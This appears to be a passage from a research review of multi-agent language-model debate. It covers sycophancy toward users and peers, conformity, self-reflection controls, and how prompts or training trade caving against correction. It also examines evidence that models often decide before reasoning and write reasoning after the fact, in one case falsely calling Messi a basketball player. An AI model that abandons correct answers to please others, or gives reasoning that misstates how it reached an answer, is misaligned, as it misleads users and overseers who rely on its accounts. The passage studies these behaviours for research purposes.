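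The negative agreement rate is a better measure of caving, since it leaves out debates that stay divided. Across the groups tested on CommonsenseQA, it had a correlation of 0.902 with the sycophancy score. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents that abandon right answers tend to do so through superficial agreement. But for the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that had changed their responses to match others. An agent that switches to a peer's wrong answer can therefore raise both measures, whatever made it switch.

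### From troublemaker to peacemaker

Yao and colleagues also tried to control sycophancy with eight different instructions. The first, for a "troublemaker", told the agent to put accuracy first and not to adjust its views to please others. The eighth, for a "peacemaker", made pleasing the other agents its primary goal, even at the cost of accuracy. The experimenters tested every combination for pairs of agents. On CommonsenseQA, the accuracies were:

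| | Worst combination | No such instruction | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen copies | 81.98% | 83.62% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 78.95% | 81.00% | 82.06% |

The Qwen copies did worst when two of them were peacemakers, explicitly instructed to please. Even then, their score fell by less than two points, probably because the copies agreed on most questions from the start.

Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, and this worked best in some of their groups, including one with three agents. The mixed pair in the table, however, did best when both models were troublemakers. It then answered about 13 more of the 1,221 questions correctly than it did without instructions. Because this was the best of 81 combinations, part of the gain is probably luck. A single Qwen model without any debate scored 85.50%, higher than every pair in the table.

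Personas mattered more on the harder MMLU-Pro questions, where the best and worst combinations for the mixed pair were 5.9 points apart.

### Correct answers that models abandon

The agents in these experiments were told to be agreeable or independent. Wynn and colleagues studied debates without such instructions, using GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all small and fairly old. When agents changed their answers, they more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Part of this imbalance is expected, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to change. It still hurts the group, because each change from right to wrong removes a correct vote.

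Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues interpret this as social influence, but a rational listener would also doubt an answer more when every peer rejects it. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that agents valued agreement for its own sake.

A second experiment tested sycophancy more directly. The prompt promised the agent a payoff for each correct answer and told it to maximise the total. If agents were avoiding disagreement by giving up answers they still judged correct, the payoff should have reduced changes from right to wrong answers. It did not reduce them significantly, and in many cases they increased. This is some evidence against sycophancy as the cause, although an imaginary payoff may be a weak way to influence a model.

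### A user's mistake in a group of six

*Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how a user's wrong belief affects a group discussion among models. A user stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six Qwen and Llama models (3 to 32 billion parameters) each replied "correct" or "incorrect". In later rounds, every model saw the user's claim and the other five models' one-word verdicts before answering again, and accuracy fell over the rounds.

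In other runs, the prompt also included a ranking of the peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how often each had endorsed a user's wrong claim when asked alone. With these rankings, the final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often. On 15 more subjects, the gain was about 14 points.

The rankings may have helped models to discount unreliable peers, but the explanation of the rankings also hinted that the user was wrong by mentioning agents that had validated "the user's incorrect stance". The user was wrong every time, so a model could score 100% by always replying "incorrect". Kasprova and colleagues found smaller improvements with randomly assigned rankings, so the hint probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Without trials in which the user is right, however, it is impossible to tell better judgement from general distrust of the user.

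The experiment also cannot separate deference to the user from deference to peers. A model that changes its verdict to "correct" after seeing several peers say so may be following the peers, but the measures count this as agreement with the user. Inertia could do little to counter either influence, because no model saw its own previous verdict. In the latitude experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, models were much more likely to change their answers when their previous answers were hidden.

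### Telling models how they relate to one another

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports on debates between agents in which no user states an opinion. The experimenters described the agents' relationships in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions. The relationships concerned attitude (how favourably agents regard one another), trust (how much they believe one another) or influence (how they respond to one another's proposals), and could be positive, negative or neutral.

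The clearest results come from a group made up of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral 8x22B, which answered 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Changing the influence relationships from negative to positive changed how initial disagreements ended:

| Outcome after an initial disagreement | Negative influence | Positive influence |
|---|---|---|
| All agree on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| All agree on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
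| Still divided | 66.2% | 23.1% |

(The first and last rows follow from the published rates of consensus and wrong consensus.)

When influence was positive rather than negative, right consensus roughly doubled and wrong consensus nearly tripled, so the share of agreements that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. Cases where a right majority of two ended up in a wrong consensus did not clearly increase. The extra wrong agreements must therefore have come mostly from disagreements in which at most one model supported the right answer at the start.

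Compared with giving no description of relationships, describing them as positive lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered two groups of models, two sets of questions and three kinds of relationship. Describing them as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. Mentioning relationships can therefore affect the answers even when the description favours neither agreement nor disagreement.

These experiments show that instructions can make models defer more to their peers. The prompt told the agents to consider their relationships when making decisions, so those that agreed more may only have been following that instruction. The experiments therefore don't show why models defer without such instructions.

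### Whether deference to peers comes from users

Models' tendency to agree with users may carry over to other models, because preference training rewards agreement with what appears in the user's turn and most debates put peers' replies there. This fits Du and colleagues' early suspicion that training had made their copies agreeable. Most of the models Kim and Khashabi tested gave way more often to an argument when it appeared in a user's message, which offers some support, though differences between their prompts weaken it.

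Shapira and colleagues provide the best evidence for a more general response. They took questions that four recent models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, varying only the claim's source. The models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an expert, reference work or tool than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. However, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

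In another of their tests, the prompt said either that the user would see the model's answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to win the user's approval in that conversation. It doesn't rule out the training account, because training could produce a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer. Both prompts also said that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any difference.

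Shapira and colleagues then searched two older, small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for weights that supported giving in to users. They set 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of the billions in the models. The models gave in to users less often and performed about as well as before on general tasks. They also responded less to credible sources, whether those sources were right or wrong. A separate search for weights that supported responses to credible sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with different examples found 70–85% of them, so the two behaviours share some weights but not all.

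Language models most plausibly defer to both users and other models because they tend to accept claims in the prompt in general, with some extra weight for claims from users. For other models, this is an inference, because none of the sources in these tests was another model in a debate. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* offers modest support, since the stated source of a wrong draft made little difference there.

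Three experiments could settle more of the question:

- Researchers could put the same argument in the same place in the conversation, attribute it to a user, a peer or nobody, and allow the model the same amount of reasoning each time. If the habit is specific to users, the user's version should have the strongest effect.
- They could test one model before and after preference training. If deference to peers is already strong beforehand, this training did not create it. If deference to users and to peers rises together, the training probably affects both.
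- They could have a user and a peer propose different wrong answers in the same prompt. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has a similar design, in which the model's own answer, the user's answer and the answer supported by a supplied text all differ. Replacing the text with a peer's argument would show which of the three the model follows.

### Whether less sycophancy means more inertia

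If the same tendency causes both sycophancy and useful updates, suppressing it should make a model repeat its first answers more often. The results of Shapira and colleagues fit this prediction. Opus 5, which adopted few of the user's suggestions, also adopted only 27% of suggestions from more credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have been surer of its first answers, but prompts that warned a model only about deferring to users reduced its response to both users and other sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated.

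Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B then gave up right answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since on questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced caving by 41.9 points and increased corrections by about 10.

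*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4–46.7% of users' correct suggestions. Models trained with a method that rewards better reasoning accepted 64.8–79.6% and still resisted wrong suggestions well.

The length of the reply matters too. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models a question, objected with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and limited how much they could write before giving a final answer. The limits are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model writes one at a time. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the results were:

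| | Up to 96 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −1.3 points | +5.7 points |

Whether such an objection helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If it gives up a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, an objection raises accuracy only when

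initial accuracy < c / (c + k)

With the short replies, this threshold is about 59%, below the model's initial accuracy of 66%, so objections lowered its accuracy. With the long replies, the threshold is about 76%, and objections helped. An objection that improves a weak model's accuracy can therefore reduce that of a stronger model.

Lee concludes that caving and self-correction no longer go together when a model can finish its reasoning. But the models gave their first answers without reasoning and could reason only after the objection, so some of the corrections might have happened if the prompt had merely asked them to think again. When Qwen3-4B had to answer at once, an intervention on its internal activity reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged.

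Neither Lee nor Shapira and colleagues tested their modified models in a debate. Their results suggest that a model made less sycophantic in these ways would keep more of its right answers when peers disagree, but would also accept fewer corrections. That could help a strong model among weaker ones, but it would hurt a model whose peers are often right when it is wrong.

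## How often answers change when no peer has spoken

Some answer changes in a debate, like some of the corrections in Lee's experiment, might have happened without any objection. To measure how many, experimenters use a self-reflection control, in which the model answers again without seeing peers' answers. They then compare the result with its answers when the prompt includes them. Hao and colleagues built their whole study around this control, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) applies it to numerical estimates, and *Who Convinced Whom?* uses it to study when in a turn a model settles on its new answer.

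### One first answer, three second prompts

The five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on some MMLU-Pro questions, and 1,040 of those questions have second-round data. This gives 5,200 first answers, of which 36.9% were right. Hao and colleagues started three separate conversations from each first answer. All three prompts contained the question, the copy's previous answer without its reasoning, and a request to reconsider. One prompt contained nothing else, another added the four peers' answers, and the third added the peers' answers and reasoning.

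The table sorts the first answers by what happened to them. An answer that changed in the control goes in the top row, regardless of what happened in the other two conversations.

| | First answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when the copy was alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept alone, but replaced by a peer's answer once the copy saw the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept in both of those cases, but replaced by a peer's answer once the copy saw the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
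| Kept in all three conversations | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

Without the control, all 2,436 changes made after seeing peers' answers would have been attributed to the peers. In 1,342 of these cases, or 55%, the copy also changed its answer when it was alone, though not always to the same one. The 960 adoptions in the second row make up 29.3% of the 3,277 answers that did not change in the control. Hao and colleagues call this share the strict-conformity rate.

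### How much of this is chance

Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same prompt three times for each of 198 GPQA questions, with the temperature set to 0. This setting should make the software always pick the most probable next token, but two answers to the same question still differed 22.4% of the time.

This is a problem for the strict-conformity rate, because each copy went through the control only once. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of changing its answer on any call, whatever its peers write. Of the copies that keep their answer in the control, 30% will still change it in the next conversation. Copies of one model also tend to choose the same few options, so the new answer will often match a peer's by coincidence. A rate of 29.3% could therefore include many changes that no peer caused.

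The totals are a safer guide. Copies changed 1,923 answers when alone and 2,436 after seeing their peers' answers. The difference of 513, or 9.9 percentage points, is too large to be luck. It is smaller than 960 partly because seeing peers' answers can also lead a copy to keep its own. In 581 cases, a copy changed its answer when alone but kept it when it could see its peers' answers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often answers change. In a separate test on GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The main experiment used "reconsider", and only on questions where the copies had already given different answers, so 37% is a high estimate of how often GPT-4o changes its answer when no peer has spoken. Both GPQA rates are below the 22.4% for fresh answers. This fits the latitude experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, in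 which a model shown its earlier answer tended to repeat it.

Extra text in a prompt can change a model's answer even if the text contains no argument. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions they had answered correctly. The models dropped 10.3% of these correct answers when the prompt asked them to double-check, and 19.7% when it contained six neutral reminders, such as one to review the question carefully. They dropped 25.7% even when six lines of text stated the correct answer they had already given. Some of the 513 extra changes in GPT-4o's answers may therefore come from the longer prompt, although GPT-4o is a stronger model and may be less affected by extra text.

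### Corrections, new errors and swaps

| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Adopted after seeing answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted only after seeing reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Copies that reconsidered alone made 1.6 corrections for every new error. The ratio was 1.2 when copies adopted a peer's answer and 0.9 when they did so only after reading the reasoning. The lower rows contain only copies that had already kept their answer at least once, so the easiest corrections had already been made. The lower ratios therefore don't prove that hearing from peers helps less than reconsidering alone.

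Of the copies that stayed wrong when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that was right. A fairer comparison leaves out the copies with no right peer and adjusts for how many peers shared each copy's first answer. In that comparison, copies that saw only answers corrected 33.1% of their wrong answers and gave up 24.4% of their right ones. Copies that also saw reasoning corrected 40.4% and gave up 32.1%. The peers' arguments made copies about seven or eight percentage points more likely to change either kind of answer, but did not make them better at telling when to change.

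### Counting heads and weighing arguments

To measure directly how the number of correct peers affects a copy, Hao and colleagues chose 250 questions on which the copy had been wrong and stayed wrong when alone. They then made up the four peers' answers, using the answer key to control how many were right, and showed the copy only those answers.

| Peers with the right answer | Copies that then answered correctly |
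|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

This is the study's strongest evidence that peers cause changes, because the copies and questions were the same in every row. The first right peer added only 8 points and the second added 47, which suggests that the copies could not recognise the right answer as soon as one peer gave it. However, the copies saw no arguments, so the experiment shows how strongly they respond to the number of peers giving an answer when they have little else to go on.

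The natural debates allow a comparison with full reasoning. The next table covers copies that kept their first answer when alone. It counts corrections only where at least one peer was right.

| Peers sharing the copy's first answer | Right answers given up: answers only | Right answers given up: with reasoning | Wrong answers corrected: answers only | Wrong answers corrected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
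| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

A copy that was right but alone in its view abandoned its answer in 94 of 98 cases after reading its peers' reasoning. The prompt may partly explain this, because it contained four arguments for other answers and none for the copy's own. Hao and colleagues showed each copy its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it. The template from *Debate or Vote* lets the copy reread its own argument.

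The peers' votes also predicted which copies would give in. Hao and colleagues fitted a formula that ranked the copies that started out right by how likely they were to give in. When the formula used four facts about the peers' votes, it ranked a copy that later gave in above one that did not 78.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it used four other features instead, such as the copy's confidence and the length of its reasoning, it did no better than guessing.

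The number of peers also mattered more than their reasons in a larger experiment by Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They told 23 open-weight models that peers had chosen a particular wrong answer. On MMLU questions that the models had answered correctly alone, they switched to the wrong answer 11.2% of the time with one peer and 22.8% with four. Giving the four peers a one-line reason raised the rate only to 24.9%, and making them sound certain lowered it to 18.6%. But a one-line reason is a weak test of whether arguments persuade models, and the models had to answer immediately.

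In a smaller test with two of their models, Hu and Qu found that a single line stating a wrong answer, with no speaker named, overturned 91.6% of right answers. The same answer from one named person overturned 51.3%. Six identical lines without a speaker also overturned more right answers (74.7%) than six different people did (62.7%). These models seem to treat a stated answer as evidence whether or not it is attributed to anyone, so "counting heads" may not be quite the right description either. Results on allies conflict as well. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, one study found that even a few correct peers reduce conformity on visual tasks, while another found that a single correct ally increases it in most models on multiple-choice questions.

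Models do respond to the content of arguments, including false ones. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues presented a correct answer to a model as its own previous answer, then had one peer support a wrong answer in four different ways. The table shows how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
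| Claim that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Empty reasoning | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The empty reasoning consisted of statements like "there is no clear reason to exclude it", which would fit any option. It made GPT-4o more likely to change its answer and DeepSeek less likely. All three models changed their answers most often in response to the specific argument.

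GPT-4o's high rates are probably inflated, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which it had seemed easy to mislead. Also, in 193 of the 500 cases, GPT-4o's real first answer had been the same wrong answer that the peer offered, so it may have just gone back to its original view.

### The same vote at a higher price

Discussion improved individual answers on the disputed questions. Accuracy was 42.2% after copies reconsidered alone, 44.5% after they saw their peers' answers and 45.9% after they read the reasoning. The majority vote over all 4,900 questions did not benefit:

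| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with reconsidering alone, sharing full reasoning made the majority answer right in 107 cases and wrong in 107 others, and it used 57% more tokens. Many of the additional right answers probably came from copies joining a majority that was already right, which raises the individual score without changing the vote. The tokens could also have been used to generate more independent answers to vote on. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that such voting did at least as well as debate at 93% of 980 matched budgets.

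Hao and colleagues tested only one round of exchange, so their result leaves open whether further rounds would have helped.

### Other models change more or less by themselves

Hao and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. The last column follows from their published counts.

| | Disputed questions used | Changed alone | Adopted a peer's answer, of those kept alone |
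|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.1% | 38.7% |

Qwen3-Plus changed nearly three-quarters of its answers when it reconsidered alone, but only 47.8% after it saw its peers' answers. Seeing those answers made it change less often, but an experimenter without this control would have seen it switch in almost half of its disputes and concluded that its peers sway it easily. The strict-conformity rate is also least reliable for such a model, because many of the answers it kept in the control would have changed if the control were repeated.

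In both models, adoptions corrected a wrong answer about as often as they made a correct one wrong (40 versus 39 for DeepSeek and 39 versus 37 for Qwen).

### An instruction to stand firm

If copies give in too easily, a prompt might help them resist. Hao and colleagues added the instruction "Do not change your answer merely because other agents selected a different option" and told copies to switch only if they could find a concrete fault in their first answer. Among the 294 copies that started with the right answer and were most at risk of giving in, accuracy rose by 14.6 percentage points. But a copy that is already right can't lose accuracy by keeping its answer, and nobody can select such copies without the answer key.

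Hao and colleagues then tried a method that needs no answer key. They used the copies' first answers to predict which of the 5,200 were most likely to switch to a peer's answer, and added the instruction for the top fifth. New errors fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1, and swaps between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. The method was good at predicting which copies would switch, but much less good at predicting which would switch from right to wrong.

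Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five prompts on their 23 models. With the strongest prompt from earlier research, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU when all their peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when all their peers were right. One prompt told models to decide on the merits, which was meant to avoid this trade-off, but it failed too. A prompt can tell a model to trust itself more without giving it any new information about who is right.

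Working through the problem can supply that information. When Hussain and Nielbo let models reason before answering, the models kept right answers 7.2 percentage points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often in the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, neither rate clearly changed. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, which weakens the result somewhat, but an independent rater who was given only the rule for dividing them classified 56 of the 57 the same way. In the experiments of Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o already reasoned before each answer, so letting it reason first could have added little.

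### Ten copies that revise alone

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with isolated revision over three rounds. Each group had ten copies of a small model. In debate, each copy read its own previous answer and the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine peers. In isolated revision, it read only its own previous answer. A further control replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers five difficult MMLU subjects. The most common answer in a group counted as the group's answer.

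| | One copy, one attempt | Debate | Revision alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| **MMLU-Hard** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

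Revision alone beat debate in all six comparisons, and debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled the accuracy of a single attempt, but revision alone did better still, so the copies could have made all of that gain without reading one another.

Most of the individual gaps are less certain than they look, because five of the six rows rest on three runs over the same 100 questions, and the significance tests treat these as 300 separate results. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard is largely due to one poor debate run, which scored 54% while the other two scored 63% and 65%. At a higher temperature, debate was slightly ahead on this benchmark, 61.7% to 60.0%. The evidence is stronger on GSM-Hard for Qwen, whose gap is small but appears in all three runs over 1,017 questions, and for Ministral, whose gap is very large.

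A long prompt full of other text seems to have been enough to disrupt Ministral's arithmetic. Unrelated reasoning accounted for 17 of the 28 points the model lost in debate. Conformity was not the main cause of the loss. In the last round of debate, Ministral's copies changed 70% of the right answers they had given in the round before, but they also agreed with one another less than copies that revised alone.

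Bertalanič and Fortuna nevertheless attribute much of the failure of debate to sycophancy, and report rates of up to 85.5% in these groups. Their measure counts every copy whose answer matches the most common answer among its peers, including copies that held that answer from the start. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, scored 97.4% on this measure in the last round on MMLU-Hard, although its copies changed only 2.2% of their answers in that round. Debate also helped Qwen3-8B more clearly than any other model on this test, where it got 90 of 100 questions right after debate and 87 after revision alone.

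## When in a turn the answer is decided

A self-reflection control shows how many answers change because of peers, but not when in a turn they change. A model that has read its peers may weigh their arguments as it writes its reasoning, or it may be explaining a choice it has already made. Batra, Thukral and colleagues tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B debated 2,400 questions for three rounds. A third of the questions covered knowledge and reasoning, a third moral and political values, and a third safety, including requests that a model should refuse. The same copies also answered alone for three rounds.

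### Stopping a model before it reasons

In the forced-answer test, the model receives its usual prompt, followed by the opening of the final-answer line at the point where its reasoning would start. The experimenters then compare the option to which the model assigns the highest probability with the answer it gave when allowed to reason.

| Model already preferred its eventual answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
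|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Answers that changed in self-reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Answers that stayed the same | 99% | 97% | 99% |

About half to two-thirds of the answer changes in debate were therefore decided before the model wrote anything. The difference from self-reflection was almost as large on questions where answers changed in both conditions (41, 16 and 36 percentage points), so it isn't due to different questions.

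The last row is weaker evidence of an early decision than it looks. In self-reflection, 65–87% of the models that were about to change their answer did not yet prefer the new one, and most of them probably still preferred the old one. A model with its earlier answer in context seems to prefer that answer at first, whether or not it keeps it after reasoning.

The test is also imperfect. Even with all of the model's reasoning in the prompt, the test recovered only 87–97% of the changed answers in debate. Many of the questions also have just two options, so a model that no longer prefers its old answer can only prefer the new one. A match may therefore mean only that the peers' replies led the model to drop its old answer, not that it has firmly settled on the new one.

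A model does some computation at every token, so the amount of text before the answer might matter in itself. To test this, in one of two controls on Qwen, Batra and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me work through this carefully," repeated to the same length. The rates hardly changed, at 62.9% in debate and 15.6% in self-reflection, which rules out length as the explanation.

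They then used reasoning Qwen had written about a different question of the same kind. The rates became 52.6% and 48.0%, so the gap between debate and self-reflection almost vanished. The effect therefore requires more than text that looks like reasoning. But the gap closed mostly because the self-reflection rate rose by 26 points, while the debate rate fell by only 13. Irrelevant reasoning may make the model less likely to keep its earlier answer, so that it switches to another option about half the time even without peers.

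### Reasoning that follows the choice

By the time a model writes that it has considered a peer's argument, it has often already chosen whether to accept it. The test measures this preference after the model has read the peer's reply, so the model may have assessed the argument without writing anything down. In that case, the written assessment is a poor guide to what changed the answer.

Models can also write reasoning to fit an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions without peers. On two of four tasks, they could predict a model's final answer almost perfectly from its internal activity just before it began to reason. They then pushed the model's internal activity toward the opposite answer while it was writing. In one case, the model supported its new answer by stating that the footballer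 Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that after experimenters alter an answer, a model's stated verdict on a proposed answer can change to match it.

But an early preference isn't always final. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model gave up more than half of its correct answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. The early predictions were also much less reliable on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

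In large models too, the point at which the answer is decided depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied forced answering to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU questions, which mainly require recall, the final answer was often available near the start of the reasoning. On the harder GPQA questions, forced answers began near chance and improved as the models reasoned. Stopping the models once their answer seemed settled reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

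These models answered without peers, but the results suggest how far the debate findings might extend. A larger model might decide earlier on easy questions, because Boppana and colleagues could read the answer sooner in DeepSeek-R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. On hard questions, its written reasoning could still change the outcome. Written working probably matters most on questions with numerical answers, but Batra and colleagues could not test these because they offer no fixed options to compare. On factual questions, all of Qwen's answer changes in debate were in place before it started writing, but there were only 60 of these questions.

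Forcing a model to answer early can't replace the reasoning it has not yet written. *Drop the Act* (2026), which also uses this method, distinguishes when an answer becomes available from whether the written steps caused it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models doing arithmetic usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of their reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that other reasoning models often moved from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning.

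### Arguments, authors and track records

The early preference can also show which parts of a peer's message matter. Batra and colleagues measured it as

m = log(probability of the peer's answer) − log(probability of the model's own last answer)

An increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about 2.7. For Qwen, seeing the peers' full replies raised m by 1.95, which multiplies the odds by about seven. Seeing only the answers raised m by 0.59, and seeing the reasoning without the final-answer line raised it by 1.31. Reasoning therefore accounted for 69% of the sum of the last two effects. The share was 60% for Gemma, and 66% for Llama on questions about values.

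These percentages don't divide a message's influence exactly. The two effects add up to less than the full message's effect for Llama and more for Gemma. The peer's answer may also appear in the reasoning before the line that the experimenters removed. As in Hao and colleagues' experiment, a more influential message isn't necessarily better.

Batra and colleagues next swapped the labels on two replies, so that the model saw its peer's text as its own previous opinion and its own text as the peer's. In a separate test, they described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table converts their results into odds:

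| Odds of an answer are multiplied by | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling its text as the model's own | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Giving its author a strong record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Making its author a professor instead of an ordinary person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The models favoured whichever text carried their own label, wherever it stood in the prompt. This seems to contradict the anonymization experiments of Choi and colleagues, in which labels usually made models favour the peer, even for the same Llama model. Timing may explain the difference, because Choi and colleagues counted answers given after reasoning, while Batra and colleagues measured the preference before the model reasoned. A model might start out favouring its own text and then, as it reasons, follow the instruction to use the other agents' opinions. But the two studies also used different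 questions, so timing may not be the reason.

The models gave a peer's track record more weight than its credentials, which is reasonable because past accuracy on similar questions is more direct evidence than a title. All three models were less inclined to adopt an answer from a peer described as a professor with a poor record than from a peer with no description.

### The path from a peer's message to the answer

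A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The model computes a weight for each earlier token, so experimenters can block the connection between two tokens by setting its weight to zero.

When Batra and colleagues blocked every later token from attending to the disagreeing peers' messages, the peers' influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma. This mainly confirms that the method works, since attention is essentially the only route from one token to another in these models. Doing the same in Qwen removed 80% of the influence. The remaining 20% probably travelled through the 24 of Qwen's 32 layers that carry a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention.

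Blocking only the final token, where the experimenters read the answer, removed 20–30% of the peers' influence. Most of the influence had already reached the tokens between the peers' messages and the answer, which include the request to answer again. This fits the finding that a model's preference has often changed by the time its reply begins. Blocking part of the model's own earlier response strengthened the peers' influence by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. The earlier response therefore weakens the peers' influence inside the model, as one would expect if having it in the context causes inertia.

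*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) looked for the layers where peers' messages change a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 questions that it could answer correctly, along with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. When it had to answer immediately, it gave the wrong answer 75.75% of the time. They then copied the model's internal state from a run without peers into the run with peers, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 12 or earlier made no difference, because later layers could still attend to the peers' messages. Copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The peers' messages therefore change the answer mainly between layers 14 and 18 of the model's 32.

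*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism in the same range of layers. Each layer contains several attention units, called heads. One head in layer 17 of a Llama 3 model copies whichever answer option it attends to. Persuasive text redirected this head from the right option to the wrong one, and its output jumped between the two instead of shifting gradually. The researchers found similar heads in three other model families. A model can thus switch answers without working through the problem again. But both studies required models to answer immediately with a letter, so neither shows whether written reasoning would have corrected the error.

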